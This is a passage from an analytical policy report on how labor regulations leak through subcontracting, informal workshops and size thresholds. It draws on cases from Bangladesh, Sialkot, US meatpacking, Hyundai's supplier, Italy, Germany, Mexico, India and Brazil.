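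The agreement covered only members of the employers' association, and a great deal of garment work is done outside it. Registered factories with too many orders pass some to unregistered workshops, which the joint monitors did not visit. Reja estimated that there were around 20,000 of these workshops, compared with about 3,500 registered factories, though nobody has an exact count. The association acknowledged that the workshops were not free of child labor. The labor law of 2006 did not cover small informal businesses either, according to Understanding Children's Work. In 2012 the US Department of Labor reported that children in informal garment production were exposed to loud noise and extreme temperatures, but cautioned that information was limited.

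Some of this work may have moved out of export factories, since a factory can pass its orders to a workshop where children sew, but children also worked in such workshops before 1992.

### Sialkot: from homes to stitching centers

Football stitching in Sialkot had already moved once to avoid regulation. According to The Conversation's *How we can protect the women who make most high quality footballs*, small factories were doing the work by 1972, but manufacturers then got around worker protection laws by sending the stitching to women in village homes. Children stitched there too, and a 1996 ILO study estimated that more than 7,000 children aged 5 to 14 did so regularly.

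In February 1997 the Sialkot Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the ILO and UNICEF signed an agreement in Atlanta to end stitching by children under 14 within 18 months. IPS's *U.S. Football Firms Try to Fight Child Labour* (1997) reported that 56 companies, including Adidas, Nike and Reebok, had joined voluntarily and committed their subcontractors. Manufacturers were to move the stitching from homes to centers that monitors could visit unannounced. This reversed the earlier move into homes and meant that monitors would not have to enter thousands of them.

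Save the Children's *Stitching Footballs* (1997) surveyed 428 households around Sialkot to learn how families lived before the change. Children's stitching provided 23 percent of household income on average, and 81 percent of the children stitched to help pay for basic needs. If the rest of a family's income came from adults' stitching, the rate per ball would have to rise by about 30 percent to replace the children's earnings. Save the Children recommended higher rates for adults, credit, and new sources of income. It also warned that hasty removal could push children into making surgical instruments, which was more dangerous, and said the programs would need at least five years to become broadly effective.

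Al Jazeera's *The hands behind the beautiful game* reported in June 2026 that monitors still inspected more than 1,400 registered stitching centers in Sialkot every four to eight weeks. Registration applies to workplaces with at least five stitchers, so a mother and two children stitching at home fall below the threshold.

There is less evidence about how well the monitoring works. The US Department of Labor had received allegations that someone warned employers when monitors were coming. The ILO replied that a computer picked the centers at random each day and that most had no telephone. The auditors objected that this description of the intended system didn't establish whether anyone had warned employers. Children probably left the registered centers, but none of these accounts shows how many moved into brick-making, surgical instrument production or unregistered stitching.

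### Women who could not leave home

Women made up 58 percent of the adult stitchers in the villages that Save the Children surveyed. Many could not go to a center because they had housework and children to look after, and their families often objected to their traveling. When Reebok brought its stitching into a new factory, many stitchers did not want to leave their villages, and the higher costs cut into its profits, according to the Carnegie Council's *Human Rights, Soccer Balls, and Better Business Practices* (1997). Save the Children proposed small single-sex centers in the villages instead. The center that Al Jazeera visited has separate sections for men and women, so some employers have made similar adjustments.

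The agreement was not the only reason women later lost work. The News' *A different ball game* cites a 2012 study that found new technology had put out of work about 16,000 women who stitched at home in Sialkot district. If so many were still stitching at home when machines replaced them, the agreement had moved much less of the work out of homes than its signers intended. In 2026 Dawn's *Exploited labour* still listed home-based workers among those without adequate wages, representation or social security.

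### When Nike withdrew its orders

Saga Sports, Nike's supplier in Sialkot, had joined the monitoring system and ran 13 stitching centers that observers considered exemplary. In November 2006 Nike announced that it would stop buying from Saga because of child labor and unauthorized home work. *Soccer Ball Production for Nike in Pakistan* (Siegmann 2008) found that children had stitched balls for Saga, mostly in home-based workshops.

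Most of Saga's 8,000 workers lost their jobs. Nike shifted orders to China and Thailand, then resumed production in Sialkot in September 2007 with a new supplier, Silver Star. Silver Star's managers claimed to have hired about two-thirds of Saga's former workers, while outside observers put the share at 10 percent. The observers must have been closer, because Silver Star employed only 850 people, about 11 percent of Saga's workforce.

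Silver Star kept all its production in one factory on the edge of the city. Nike could monitor it more easily there, but most village women could not go there to work. About 80 percent of the women's jobs at Saga and its sub-centers disappeared. Siegmann met one former Saga stitcher who now worked with about a dozen others in a home-based workshop for a different exporter, at about 62 cents a ball. Nike's response to unauthorized home work had led at least one woman from a stitching center into a home workshop. Such a severe penalty also gives workers a reason to keep quiet about violations, since they may lose their jobs if the buyer finds out.

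### Removing children at once or as alternatives open

Immediate removal makes most sense where the work is so dangerous that nearly any alternative would be safer. Garment sewing and football stitching were hard on children, but stone-crushing and brick-making were worse. Immediate removal also scatters the children before anyone records their names, so a later program can't find them, as happened in Bangladesh.

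Gradual removal depends on partners who may lose interest. The committee that coordinated the Bangladesh agreement met 26 times in 1996, four times in 1997, and three times in each of the next two years. The partners dropped the stipend in 2000. They had proposed a fine of $1,000 for violations, but the employers' association agreed to only $100. The monitors eventually identified almost three times as many children as the first survey had found, so owners must have hidden children in 1995, hired more afterward, or both. Delay also leaves children at work and gives employers time to get better at hiding them.

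A ban on new hiring can begin at once, because children already at work keep their wages. If the minimum age is 14, every twelve-year-old in the factory will be old enough to work there within two years. The partners could register the children before buyers announce a deadline, then move them into school as places open, starting with the youngest. For those who leave, the payment has to start when the wage stops and come close to replacing it. A hiring ban still costs some families income, because a worker's younger sister can't take a job she would otherwise have had. She would also be left out if schools and stipends were limited to registered workers, as they were in Bangladesh.

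## Subcontracting: making the buyer answer for the work it gives out

In November 2012, a fire at the Tazreen Fashions factory outside Dhaka killed more than 100 garment workers. Labels and documents found in the ashes linked the factory to Walmart and Sears. According to SOMO's *Hidden subcontracting in the garment industry*, both companies said that they had no relationship with Tazreen and that other suppliers had sent the work there without authorization. Buyers can often say this because one firm may order a product, another accept the order and a third employ the workers. Labor law usually holds only the employer responsible.

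### How buyers became separate from employers

The economist David Weil, who later ran the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, calls such workplaces "fissured". He argues that large lead firms still determine the market conditions that shape wages but no longer employ the people who do the work. The direct employers compete much more fiercely with one another, which encourages them to break the law. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *In conversation with David Weil*, he traced part of the change to investors, who pressed companies throughout the 1980s to focus on their core competencies.

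Suppose sewing a jacket lawfully costs 9, and a brand pays a factory 10. The brand then cuts its price to 8.5. The factory would lose 0.5 on every jacket it sewed itself, so it pays an unregistered workshop 7.5 and keeps its old margin of 1. If the workshop is no more efficient than the factory, it has to underpay its workers by at least 1.5 per jacket, which is the amount the brand saved. Only the workshop has broken the wage law. If an inspector closes it, the factory can offer the same price to another one.

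Deadlines can have a similar effect. A full factory may still accept an order for fear of losing the customer, then subcontract whatever it can't finish.

### Evidence from 32,477 clothing orders

*Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) measures how often suppliers pass work on without permission. It uses records from an Asian company that matches clothing buyers with factories and supervises production. The company kept a list of factories that had passed a building inspection. After the Rana Plaza collapse of 2013, one of its divisions began to record which orders went to factories not on the list. Its staff knew where the sewing took place because they already checked the quality of each order during production. Suppliers did not know anyone was recording their answers, and nobody penalized them.

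The division delivered 32,477 orders between October 2013 and May 2014, mostly for lesser-known North American brands. Suppliers had sent 36.4 percent of them to unauthorized factories.

| Supplier's practice | Suppliers | Share of all orders | Share of their orders subcontracted without authorization | Share of all unauthorized subcontracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never subcontracted | 128 | 35.6% | 0% | 0% |
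| Sometimes subcontracted | 72 | 57.9% | 51.7% | 82% |
| Always subcontracted | 26 | 6.4% | 100% | 18% |

The last column follows from the two before it. A buyer that dropped every supplier in the bottom row would eliminate less than a fifth of the problem, because most of it came from factories that also did a lot of sewing themselves.

The best predictor of unauthorized subcontracting was whether the factory had subcontracted its previous order. If it had, it was 87 percent more likely to subcontract the next one, even after Caro and colleagues accounted for how often each factory usually did so. They suggested that a backlog affects several orders in a row, though a factory may also send out similar orders together, such as the same shirt in three colors.

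Price mattered less than critics of the industry might expect. When a factory was paid 25 percent less than usual for a type of garment, unauthorized subcontracting was 9 percent more likely, which would raise the average rate from 36 percent to about 40 percent. But prices were compared with the factory's own past prices, so the result can't capture the effect of prices that had been too low for years.

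Suppliers were more likely to subcontract orders with long lead times, contrary to the usual complaint that tight deadlines lead to subcontracting. These orders tend to be for basic garments that small informal factories can make. However, only 5 percent of the orders had lead times of six weeks or less, so the study provides little evidence about fast fashion.

Orders from major brands were 22 percent less likely to go to unauthorized factories. Caro and colleagues thought these brands try harder to prevent unauthorized subcontracting because they have more reputation to lose. If they are right, publicity reduces the practice mainly among suppliers of well-known brands.

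A simple statistical model correctly predicted whether an order would stay in its authorized factory for more than 82 percent of the orders held back for testing. Guessing that every order stayed would have been right about 64 percent of the time. UCLA Anderson Review reported that buyers could flag risky orders using data they already have. Buyers do seem to have the prices and lead times, but they would first need someone to find out where their past orders went.

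The 36.4 percent measures lost oversight, not labor violations, because an unauthorized factory is not necessarily illegal. The suppliers' candor also depended on the absence of penalties. Caro and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Plambeck and Taylor in which more auditing can lead suppliers to put more effort into hiding subcontracting than into avoiding it.

### Children cleaning American meatpacking plants

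In the United States, the buyer and the employer can be different companies inside a single building. Packers Sanitation Services Inc. (PSSI) had contracts to clean about 450 meat plants, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers. Federal investigators examined 55 of the plants and found that PSSI had employed at least 102 children aged 13 to 17 on overnight shifts at 13 of them, in eight states. The children used caustic chemicals to clean bone saws and machines that split animals' heads, and at least three were injured.

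The US Department of Labor's *More than 100 children illegally employed in hazardous jobs, federal investigation finds* (2023) lists the plants where PSSI employed the children. Of the 102 children, 75 worked at a Cargill plant in Kansas and JBS plants in Nebraska and Minnesota. PSSI's own systems had flagged some workers as minors, but the company ignored the flags.

PSSI paid a penalty of $15,138 for each child, the legal maximum. The total was $1,544,076, or about $91 for each of the company's 17,000 employees, and the plants' owners paid none of it. If every plant had faced a 55-in-450 chance of an investigation, and investigators always found the children, the expected penalty would have been about $1,850 per child. The real chance of an investigation before 2022 was presumably lower.

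Changing the contractor did not end child labor violations at the Seaboard Triumph Foods pork plant in Sioux City, Iowa. Qvest, a cleaning company, employed 11 children there between September 2019 and September 2023. Fayette Janitorial Service then took over the contract and employed nine children. It rehired some of the children who had worked for Qvest, according to the US Department of Labor's *Qvest LLC must pay $171K*. Both contractors paid penalties. Seaboard Triumph told The Washington Times (2024) that the department had not accused it of wrongdoing.

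The ban on hazardous work by minors applied to both contractors, so this was not leakage. But the owner controlled the plant and could choose who cleaned it. A penalty that falls only on the contractor gives the owner little reason to ask why the same children are still working there.

### The litigation over Hyundai's supplier

The US Department of Labor tried to hold Hyundai Motor Manufacturing Alabama responsible for child labor at a factory that made parts for it. According to the department's complaint, a 13-year-old girl worked 50 to 60 hours a week at SMART Alabama's factory in Luverne from July 2021 to February 2022, running machines that shaped sheet metal into car parts. A staffing agency, Best Practice Service, had hired her. The authorities learned of her job only after she failed to come home one evening and police issued a missing-child alert.

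In May 2024 the department sued all three companies. It argued that they jointly employed the girl and that they had shipped goods made in violation of child labor law, according to WilmerHale's *Department of Labor Accuses Hyundai of Child Labor Violations for Supplier Conduct* (2024). The department also asked the court to make the companies give up the profits. Hyundai replied, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), that it was unfair to hold the company accountable for its suppliers' practices.

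SMART allegedly had closer ties to Hyundai than an ordinary supplier does, though. Repairer Driven News' *DOL alleges Hyundai supplier used child labor in Alabama facility* (2024) reported the department's allegation that Hyundai Motor America had owned 72.45 percent of SMART's parent company. Buchalter's *Chavez-DeRemer v. HMMA* (2025) summarized the other alleged ties: the Alabama manufacturer had provided more than $100 million in financing, supplied equipment, placed its officers on SMART's board and kept the right to audit SMART's compliance with child labor law.

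In September 2025 Chief Judge Emily Marks let the case against Hyundai and SMART proceed. She ruled that the department had plausibly alleged both joint employment and that Hyundai knew or should have known about the violations. She dismissed the claims against the staffing agency because it had gone out of business, so an injunction would have achieved nothing. As of June 2026, Law360's *Chavez-DeRemer v. Hyundai Motor Manufacturing Alabama, LLC et al (MAG2)* listed no later ruling or settlement.

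No court has decided that Hyundai employed the girl. Even if the department wins, the precedent may not help much against a buyer that owns no part of its supplier and has no seat on its board. But the agency's disappearance shows why a government might want to sue a company further up the supply chain.

### Lists of outworkers

The mildest remedy is to make a firm that gives out work keep a list of where the work goes. Britain required this in some trades from 1891, and an Act of 1895 made firms send their lists to the inspectors. A list helps an inspector find a workshop, but it does not oblige the firm to do anything about conditions there.

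In *Women and the Factory Acts*, Beatrice Webb supported a stronger clause in the 1895 bill, calling it "pre-eminently important". The clause made anyone who gave out work responsible for the places where others did it. In a diary published in *Problems of Modern Industry*, she described taking a job as a trouser finisher in an East London clothing shop. The factory rules hung there in a frame, but she noticed that the coats in the shop window had evidently come from elsewhere.

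Webb argued that a worker can't bargain about conditions such as ventilation or the safety of machinery. A dressmaker's assistant can't measure her share of the air in a room before she accepts a job. If the law doesn't set these conditions, competition among employers will. The argument is even stronger for outwork, because a small master who pays for a better room may lose the order to one who doesn't. The giver-out can pay a price that covers a better room, or send the work elsewhere.

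Employers opposed the bill, with help from campaigners for women's suffrage who objected to special restrictions on women. Webb pointed out that this clause applied equally to men. Parliament passed the clause in a weak form. An inspector had to warn the giver-out in writing that a particular place was dangerous to health, and sending more work there became an offense only after a month. A firm could use a bad workshop without penalty until an inspector found it, and then move to another.

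Caro and colleagues' data provide a modern test of using a list of authorized factories without penalties. More than a third of the orders went to factories that weren't on the list, even though suppliers could ask to see it at any time and the division's staff knew when an order had gone elsewhere.

### Stopping the goods

A government can also restrict trade in goods made under illegal labor conditions. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, which set the US minimum wage, bars firms from shipping goods across state lines if they were made in violation of its standards. These are known as "hot goods". Congress had tried a similar ban against child labor in 1916, but the Supreme Court struck that law down two years later. The Court reversed itself in *U.S. v. Darby* (1941), a case about a Georgia lumber maker who paid less than the minimum of 25 cents an hour. Justice Stone wrote that Congress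 could stop interstate commerce from spreading poor labor conditions to other states.

The child labor version covers everything that leaves an establishment within 30 days of the illegal employment, even if the child never touched it. A factory that employs one child for a week may therefore be unable to ship a month's production. This puts strong pressure on a buyer that needs the goods, since a car plant without door panels may have to stop its assembly line. In 2022 the department obtained a court order barring SL Alabama, another Hyundai supplier, from shipping such goods, according to the US Department of Labor's *Federal court orders Hyundai, Kia auto parts manufacturer to stop employing minors*.

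The best evidence that the rule can change buyers' behavior comes from the clothing industry. In the late 1990s the department persuaded garment manufacturers to monitor their contractors by threatening to block shipments. Weil studied random samples of contractors for *Public Enforcement/Private Monitoring* (2005) and found much less underpayment where the monitoring was strict. Manufacturers that agreed to strict monitoring may have used better contractors to begin with, so the agreements may not explain all of the difference. Still, the threat got private firms to inspect far more workshops than the government could have.

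The rule has two weaknesses. First, the law protects a buyer that acquires the goods in good faith and has the producer's written assurance of compliance, so buyers may rely on a signature instead of an inspection. Second, a blocked shipment can cost so much that even an innocent firm will give in to the threat. In 2012 the department threatened to block shipments of fresh blueberries from Oregon growers, who paid and waived their right to appeal so they could ship the fruit before it rotted. A federal court later set the settlements aside because the growers had signed under economic duress. A regulator that wants to keep this power needs to offer a hearing within days, or let a firm ship its goods after posting a bond.

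US customs law applies a similar ban to imports made with forced labor.

### Making the buyer pay the wages

A 1999 California law made companies that contracted out garment manufacturing guarantee the minimum wage and overtime of their contractors' workers. But each company owed unpaid wages only in proportion to its share of the contractor's work. If a contractor sewed for five labels, a worker might have to show how much of her time had gone to each.

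The limit on who the law covered was a bigger problem. Retailers argued that they were customers, not garment manufacturers, and bought through an intermediary that contracted with the sewing shops. The retailer could still set the price, but the intermediary was the guarantor. As with the British workshop law of 1867, coverage depended on something the business controlled, here the number of firms in the chain.

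A second law, Senate Bill 62, took effect in January 2022 and extended the guarantee to any brand that contracts for garment production, however many subcontractors stand between the brand and the worker. Each firm in the chain is now liable for the full amount. A worker can use the labels she sewed as evidence of who ordered the clothes. The law also banned most piece rates, which had made it hard to determine what a worker should have earned.

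There is little evidence yet on whether the new law has raised pay. The US Department of Labor found that 85 percent of the Southern California garment contractors it surveyed in 2016 had violated federal wage law, compared with 80 percent in its 2022 survey. One contractor in the 2022 survey had paid as little as $1.58 an hour. The difference between the surveys is small, and the second isn't a fair test of the new law because investigators also examined pay from before the law took effect.

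Liability for unpaid wages may also be too small a sum to change a buyer's conduct. In the jacket example, the brand saved 1.5 by paying a price that did not cover lawful wages. If its chance of having to pay those wages later is one in five, the expected cost is 0.3 and the low price is still profitable. Doubling the award raises the cost only to 0.6. A buyer has a financial reason to pay a lawful price when

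$$\text{chance of having to pay} \times \text{multiple of the unpaid wages} > 1$$

If the chance of having to pay is one in five, the award would have to exceed five times the unpaid wages to deter a violation. Buyer liability can therefore compensate workers whose employer has disappeared but do little to prevent the next violation. To deter violations, it needs either larger awards or claims that workers can bring without losing their jobs.

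### Liability based on control

Other laws apply to a buyer only if it controls the work. In January 2025 Perdue Farms agreed to pay $4 million after the Labor Department concluded that the company and a staffing agency had jointly employed children at its poultry plant in Accomac, Virginia. The children had cut up chickens with electric knives. ABC News' *Perdue agrees to pay $4 million after children worked hazardous jobs* reported that the $4 million would go to the children and to organizations working against child labor, and that Perdue would pay a separate $150,000 fine. According to EHS Today, the department also found that Perdue had broken the hot goods rule.

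Bloomberg Law's *Perdue Farms Found Jointly Liable For Illegal Child Labor* (2025) called the agreement a rare move by the department. Accomac was also one of the two plants where the department had found children cleaning for Fayette. Because two contractors had employed children in the same plant, Perdue could hardly blame the problem on one bad supplier.

A control test lets a buyer avoid liability by controlling its contractors less. The law firm Buchalter drew this conclusion from the Hyundai ruling. It advised companies that license their brand to demand that licensees comply with child labor law, but to avoid directing how they hire, schedule or supervise minors, because doing so risks joint employment. This is sensible advice for a company worried about lawsuits, but it may discourage the firm best able to stop a child labor violation from getting involved.

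South Korea applied a control test to collective bargaining. Under an amendment in force since March 10, 2026, a company counts as an employer if it substantially and specifically determines the working conditions of another firm's employees. It must then bargain with their union over the conditions it controls. For example, a shipyard that sets the hours of a contractor's welders may have to negotiate over hours, but not over a bonus that only the contractor decides. The law is too new to judge its effect on pay, and it does little for workers without a union. Its advantage is that workers don't have to prove a violation before the buyer must bargain with their union.

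Italian courts have asked whether a buyer supervised its suppliers properly. Since 2024 the court in Milan has placed several fashion companies under judicial administration, including units of Armani, Dior and Valentino, because their negligence had helped suppliers exploit workers. The court can do this even if the company is not guilty of the exploitation itself. A court-appointed administrator oversees how the company selects and checks its suppliers while the business keeps running.

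In July 2025 the court did the same to Loro Piana, a maker of cashmere clothing. The company had ordered jackets from a firm with no production capacity. That firm passed the work to a second firm, which passed it to Chinese-owned workshops. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued in *A Troubling Pattern in Luxury* that such cases confirmed that subcontracting is the norm in the industry, and it urged other governments to copy the Italian prosecutors.

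This approach avoids the weakness of the control test, because a company can't defend itself by showing that it did not supervise its suppliers. But it depends on prosecutors tracing each chain from a workshop back to a brand. The court released the Armani and Dior units within a year, after they had improved their controls. That suggests the companies took the order seriously, but better supplier files don't show that pay in the workshops rose.

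### Banning contractors from core work

The strongest remedy is to ban subcontracting and require the buyer to employ the workers directly. Germany did this in its meat industry after COVID-19 infected more than a thousand workers at a Tönnies slaughterhouse in June 2020. Large plants had relied on subcontractors, who recruited workers from Romania, Bulgaria and other countries and often housed them too. In 2019, inspectors in North Rhine-Westphalia had found nearly 9,000 violations at 30 large plants, many involving excessive hours.

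From January 2021, only a plant's own employees could slaughter animals, cut up carcasses or process meat there. A ban on temporary agency workers followed in April, with a limited exception for meat processing that expired in 2024. The law also required electronic recording of working hours. Tönnies moved about 6,000 workers onto its own payroll by the start of 2021. Later that year the employers and the food workers' union agreed on an industry minimum wage of €10.80 an hour, when the national minimum was €9.60. The workers' new status probably helped the union, and a labor shortage may have helped too.

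Direct employment ended the dispute over who was responsible for wages and hours. It did not necessarily change who gave orders on the factory floor, because plants often hired the subcontractors' foremen along with their crews. The German law also exempts butchers' businesses with fewer than 50 employees and does not cover cleaning. A ban with the same wording would not have affected PSSI's contracts, even though PSSI had hired the children to clean.

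Mexico applied a similar idea to the whole economy. Many companies had placed their staff in separate payroll firms, often their own affiliates, partly to avoid a legal duty to share 10 percent of profits with employees. A reform in April 2021 banned companies from supplying staff to other companies. Contractors may still provide specialized services outside the client's main business, but they must register with the Labor Ministry. A client that uses an unregistered contractor can lose its tax deduction for the cost, so its accountants have a reason to check the registration.

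The government reported that nearly 3 million workers moved to the payroll of the company they actually worked for. This number overstates how much their working lives changed, because many kept the same job and boss, with a different company name on their payslip. They could still gain financially, since the move made them eligible for profit sharing, though the reform also capped those payments.

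*Outsourcing Policy and Worker Outcomes* (Estefan, Gerhard and colleagues, 2024) supports a more favorable view. It tracked Mexican manufacturing plants before and after the ban. Outsourcing fell drastically and wages rose, without a loss of output or employment. Wages had been furthest below the value of workers' output in the largest firms, which suggests that these firms could afford to pay more. This is the best evidence for any remedy in this group, but it comes from established factories. It can't show what happened in small unregistered firms, or whether some contractors now describe ordinary work as a specialized service.

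### Will buyers abandon small suppliers?

Opponents of buyer liability argue that it will drive buyers away from small suppliers, even law-abiding ones. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose checking a supplier costs a buyer 5,000 a year, whatever the supplier's size. For a factory that makes 100,000 garments a year, the check adds 0.05 to the cost of each garment. For a workshop that makes 2,000, it adds 2.50, which may be more than the workshop's entire profit. Nike made a similar choice in Sialkot when it replaced Saga Sports with a supplier that had a single factory.

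The best response is to share the cost of inspections. In Sialkot, one monitoring program visits stitching centers that supply many different brands, so a small center doesn't need a separate inspection for each customer. A public register of inspected workshops could also prevent repeat inspections. Exempting small suppliers would save them the cost too, but a buyer could escape liability by dividing its orders among enough small firms.

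A buyer also has less to gain from dropping a supplier if it remains liable for the work it already ordered. Under California's law, a brand that drops a contractor still owes the wages the contractor's workers earned making its clothes. Legislators could also require a notice period, so that a supplier has time to correct a violation before it loses the contract.

Caro and colleagues' data suggest another limit on buyers' ability to drop suppliers. If the buyers in their study had dropped every factory that subcontracted even one order without permission, they would have lost 98 of 226 suppliers and 64 percent of their orders. Few buyers could replace that much production quickly. It would be cheaper to pay enough for the orders most at risk of being subcontracted and to ask, before placing them, whether the factory has room to do the work.

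## Small and unregistered firms: size thresholds and selective inspection

Size exemptions in ordinary labor law, like exemptions from buyer liability, can invite evasion. They are also one of two ways work ends up in the informal sector; the other is lack of inspection. If a safety rule starts at ten workers, a workshop with eight can legally ignore it. A workshop with twelve must follow the rule, but its workers may be no safer if no inspector ever comes. Lowering the threshold could help only the smaller workshop.

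### A firm of 19

Suppose a rule applies to firms with 20 or more workers and costs them 50 a year for each worker. A firm of 19 pays nothing. If it hires one more person, it owes 50 for all 20, or 1,000. If each additional worker brings in 200 of profit before the cost of the rule, hiring the twentieth loses the firm 800. Growing to *n* workers pays only when

$$200 \times (n - 19) > 50 \times n$$

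The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 26, so a firm in this position either stops at 19 or grows to at least 26. If every firm faced the same costs, a chart of firm sizes would show an excess of firms at 19 and none from 20 to 25. Economists call the excess just below the threshold "bunching".

The owner can also grow without obeying the rule, and each way of doing so leaves a different trace.

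| What the owner does | Trace in the data |
|---|---|
| Stops hiring at 19 | Too many firms at 19, too few just above, and unusually slow growth among firms near the line |
| Splits a firm of 25 into firms of 12 and 13 | New firms with the same owner, address or customers as an old one |
| Hires the extra workers through a labor contractor | Direct employment stays flat while output and contract labor rise |
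| Leaves the extra workers off the books | Electricity use and sales are too high for the reported workforce, and household surveys find more workers than employers report |

Bunching of firms just below a size threshold doesn't by itself show that the rule prevented hiring. An owner who employs 25 people but reports 19 looks the same in the data as one who stopped hiring at 19. Hiring through a contractor avoids the rule only if the law excludes the contractor's workers from the headcount or from its protection.

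### Contract labor in Indian factories

India's law on layoffs protected only permanent workers. A 1976 amendment to the Industrial Disputes Act of 1947 required factories with more than 300 workers to get government permission before laying workers off or closing. Parliament lowered the threshold to 100 in 1982, and some states lowered it to 50. An employer who dismissed workers without permission risked a heavy fine and prison. But a factory needed no permission to send contract workers back to the staffing company that supplied them.

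A 1970 law was supposed to limit contract labor. It required factories with 20 or more contract workers to register and let the government ban contract labor from a factory's core work. It did not say whether a factory had to hire those workers permanently after a ban. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that factories did not have to, which made contract labor much less risky for employers.

Bertrand, Hsieh and Tsivanidis (2025), in *Contract Labor and Establishment Growth in India*, used the ruling to study how factories responded to the layoff law. Between 2000 and 2015, the contract share of non-managerial jobs rose from 21 to 40 percent in factories with more than 100 workers, but only from 14 to 17 percent in those with fewer than 50. By 2015, 40 percent of factories with more than 500 workers got at least half their workers from contractors.

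The contract share had begun to rise in larger factories in the 1990s, when some states relaxed their rules, but it rose much faster after the ruling. It rose more in districts that were close to staffing companies in 1990. Large factories grew over the same period, while the size of service businesses, which the layoff rule did not cover, changed little. Bertrand and colleagues used electricity consumption and sales to test the increase, and concluded that factories had not merely begun to report contract workers they already had.

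Contractors supplied more than guards and cleaners. In a 2015 survey of about 100 factories in the state of Haryana, most of those that used contract workers had them work alongside permanent staff. So the evidence is strong that employers used contractors to get around the layoff rule, though this was probably not their only motive. Bertrand and colleagues found that contract labor also held down the pay of permanent workers in large factories.

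The number of permanent jobs lost is harder to determine. Suppose a factory has 158 permanent workers and 42 contract workers, a contract share of 21 percent. The share would rise to 40 percent if the factory added 63 contract workers and dismissed nobody, or if it replaced 38 permanent workers with contract workers. The leakage ratio is undefined for the expansion and 1 for the replacement.

Contract workers kept their legal rights on hours, safety and social security, so they mainly lacked job security. Whether a worker was worse off depends on the job she would otherwise have had. In surveys from 2017 and 2018, 32 percent of formal contract workers had moved into permanent jobs a year later, a higher rate than for day laborers or the self-employed. Bertrand and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that easier access to contract labor raised manufacturing productivity by 7.3 percent,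 because large factories could expand with less fear of being stuck with workers they no longer needed.

### The dispute over Besley and Burgess

*Can Labor Regulation Hinder Economic Performance?* (Besley and Burgess, 2004) compared Indian states from 1958 to 1992 and claimed that labor law had pushed production out of registered factories. It scored each state's amendments to the Industrial Disputes Act as +1 if they favored workers and −1 if they favored employers, then added up the scores over time. In states whose amendments favored workers on balance, output, employment and investment fell in registered manufacturing, while output rose in unregistered manufacturing. Urban poverty also increased.

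This looks like leakage, but the result depends on how Besley and Burgess scored the amendments. Bhattacharjea (2006), in *Labour Market Regulation and Industrial Performance in India*, criticized the index and how researchers had used it. INET's *The Bogus Paper That Gutted Workers’ Rights* lists the main objections: Besley and Burgess misread some amendments, misdated at least one, gave very different changes the same score and ignored other labor laws. Besley and Burgess's data appendix shows how crude the scoring could be. A 1949 amendment in Andhra Pradesh made strikes harder by letting the government declare any industry a public utility in an emergency, or when the public interest required it. The amendment scored −1 whether or not the government ever used this power.

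The study is also a poor test of the layoff threshold, which didn't exist for the first half of the period. After 1982 a factory could avoid the threshold by staying below 100 workers, or 50 in some states, but a factory with electric power had to shrink to about 10 to escape registration. A rise in unregistered output therefore can't show how many firms stayed below the layoff threshold. The result's direction is plausible, but I wouldn't use it to estimate a leakage ratio. The study of contract labor is more convincing because it uses a dated court ruling and differences between factories, without scoring each state's laws.

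### The thresholds in India's labor codes

On November 21, 2025, India replaced 29 national labor laws with four codes. *Impact of India's New Labour Codes on Workers* (Mehrotra and Sarkar, 2025) lists most of the new thresholds, and *India Notifies All Four Labor Codes Ushering in Landmark Workforce Reforms* (India Briefing) gives the one for safety committees.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
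| General safety and working conditions | 10 workers |
| Health insurance, maternity benefits and end-of-service payments | 10 workers |
| Government permission for layoffs and closures | 300 workers (previously 100) |
| Written employment conditions, known as standing orders | 300 workers (previously 100) |
| Safety committee | 500 workers |

The argument for the higher layoff threshold is that a factory with 150 workers can now hire in a good year without needing permission to lay workers off in a bad one. Reuters' *India's new labour codes* (2025) also noted that the change makes compliance easier for smaller firms. Bertrand and colleagues' findings support this argument and also suggest that a factory with 100 to 299 workers now has less reason to use contractors, because it can dismiss its own employees just as freely.

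Mehrotra and Sarkar objected that such firms may replace permanent workers with employees on fixed-term contracts, which the codes now allow in every industry. This may happen, but the higher threshold makes it less likely because it also makes permanent workers in a firm of 150 easier to dismiss. Mehrotra and Sarkar also wrote that a very high share of formal firms cluster just below 100 workers, though they gave no figures. If they are right, that is a reason to raise the threshold, at least for firms that want to grow. Permanent workers in firms with 100 to 299 employees clearly lose, because the government no longer reviews layoffs there in advance.

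Their objection to the lower thresholds is stronger. A press can crush a hand as easily in a shop of eight as in a factory of eighty, so exempting small firms from basic safety rules is hard to justify. A legislature could answer the usual defense, that small firms can't afford the paperwork, by exempting them from the paperwork while still requiring a guard on the press.

It is too early to measure the codes' effects. Dutta Chowdhury and Shukla wrote in *India's new Labour Codes* (July 2026) that states were still introducing their own rules.

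### What inspections did in Brazil and Mexico

India had one labor inspector for more than 20,000 workers, a ratio Mehrotra and Sarkar called practically meaningless. Brazil had about one for every 19,000 formal workers in 2016, and its inspections had measurable effects. The two ratios may cover different groups of workers, however.

Comparisons of towns with many and few inspections are hard to learn much from, because inspectors tend to go where they expect violations. In *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and Informality*, Almeida and Carneiro (2012) instead relied on the distance Brazilian inspectors drive to firms from local offices. More inspectors in a state should make the most difference in towns far from an office. In a simple comparison of states in their online appendix (2011), doubling the number of inspectors per firm went with about 10 percent more inspections and 1.7 percentage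 points less informal work for each hour's drive from the office, relative to towns next to the office.

Their explanation depends on how much a formal job is worth to the worker. Suppose legally required benefits cost an employer 20 and are worth 20 to the worker. An employer who used to pay 100 without benefits can pay 80 with them, and the worker is no better off. But if the minimum wage is 100, the employer can't cut the worker's pay. The job is then worth 120, which gives informal workers a reason to want it, but it also costs the employer 120, which is a reason to offer fewer such jobs. In an earlier study, *Enforcement of labor regulation and firm size*, Almeida and Carneiro (2009) found that stricter enforcement limited firm size and raised unemployment.

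Lira, Freguglia and colleagues (2026), in *When the Inspector Knocks at the Door*, followed 50,639 Brazilian workplaces that inspectors visited exactly once between 2007 and 2017. Over the three years after a visit, employment fell by 7.8 percent relative to workplaces not yet visited, mainly because the inspected workplaces hired fewer people. The fines can't explain this drop, since they averaged less than $500 and even workplaces that received no penalty shrank. Managers probably concluded that another visit had become more likely.

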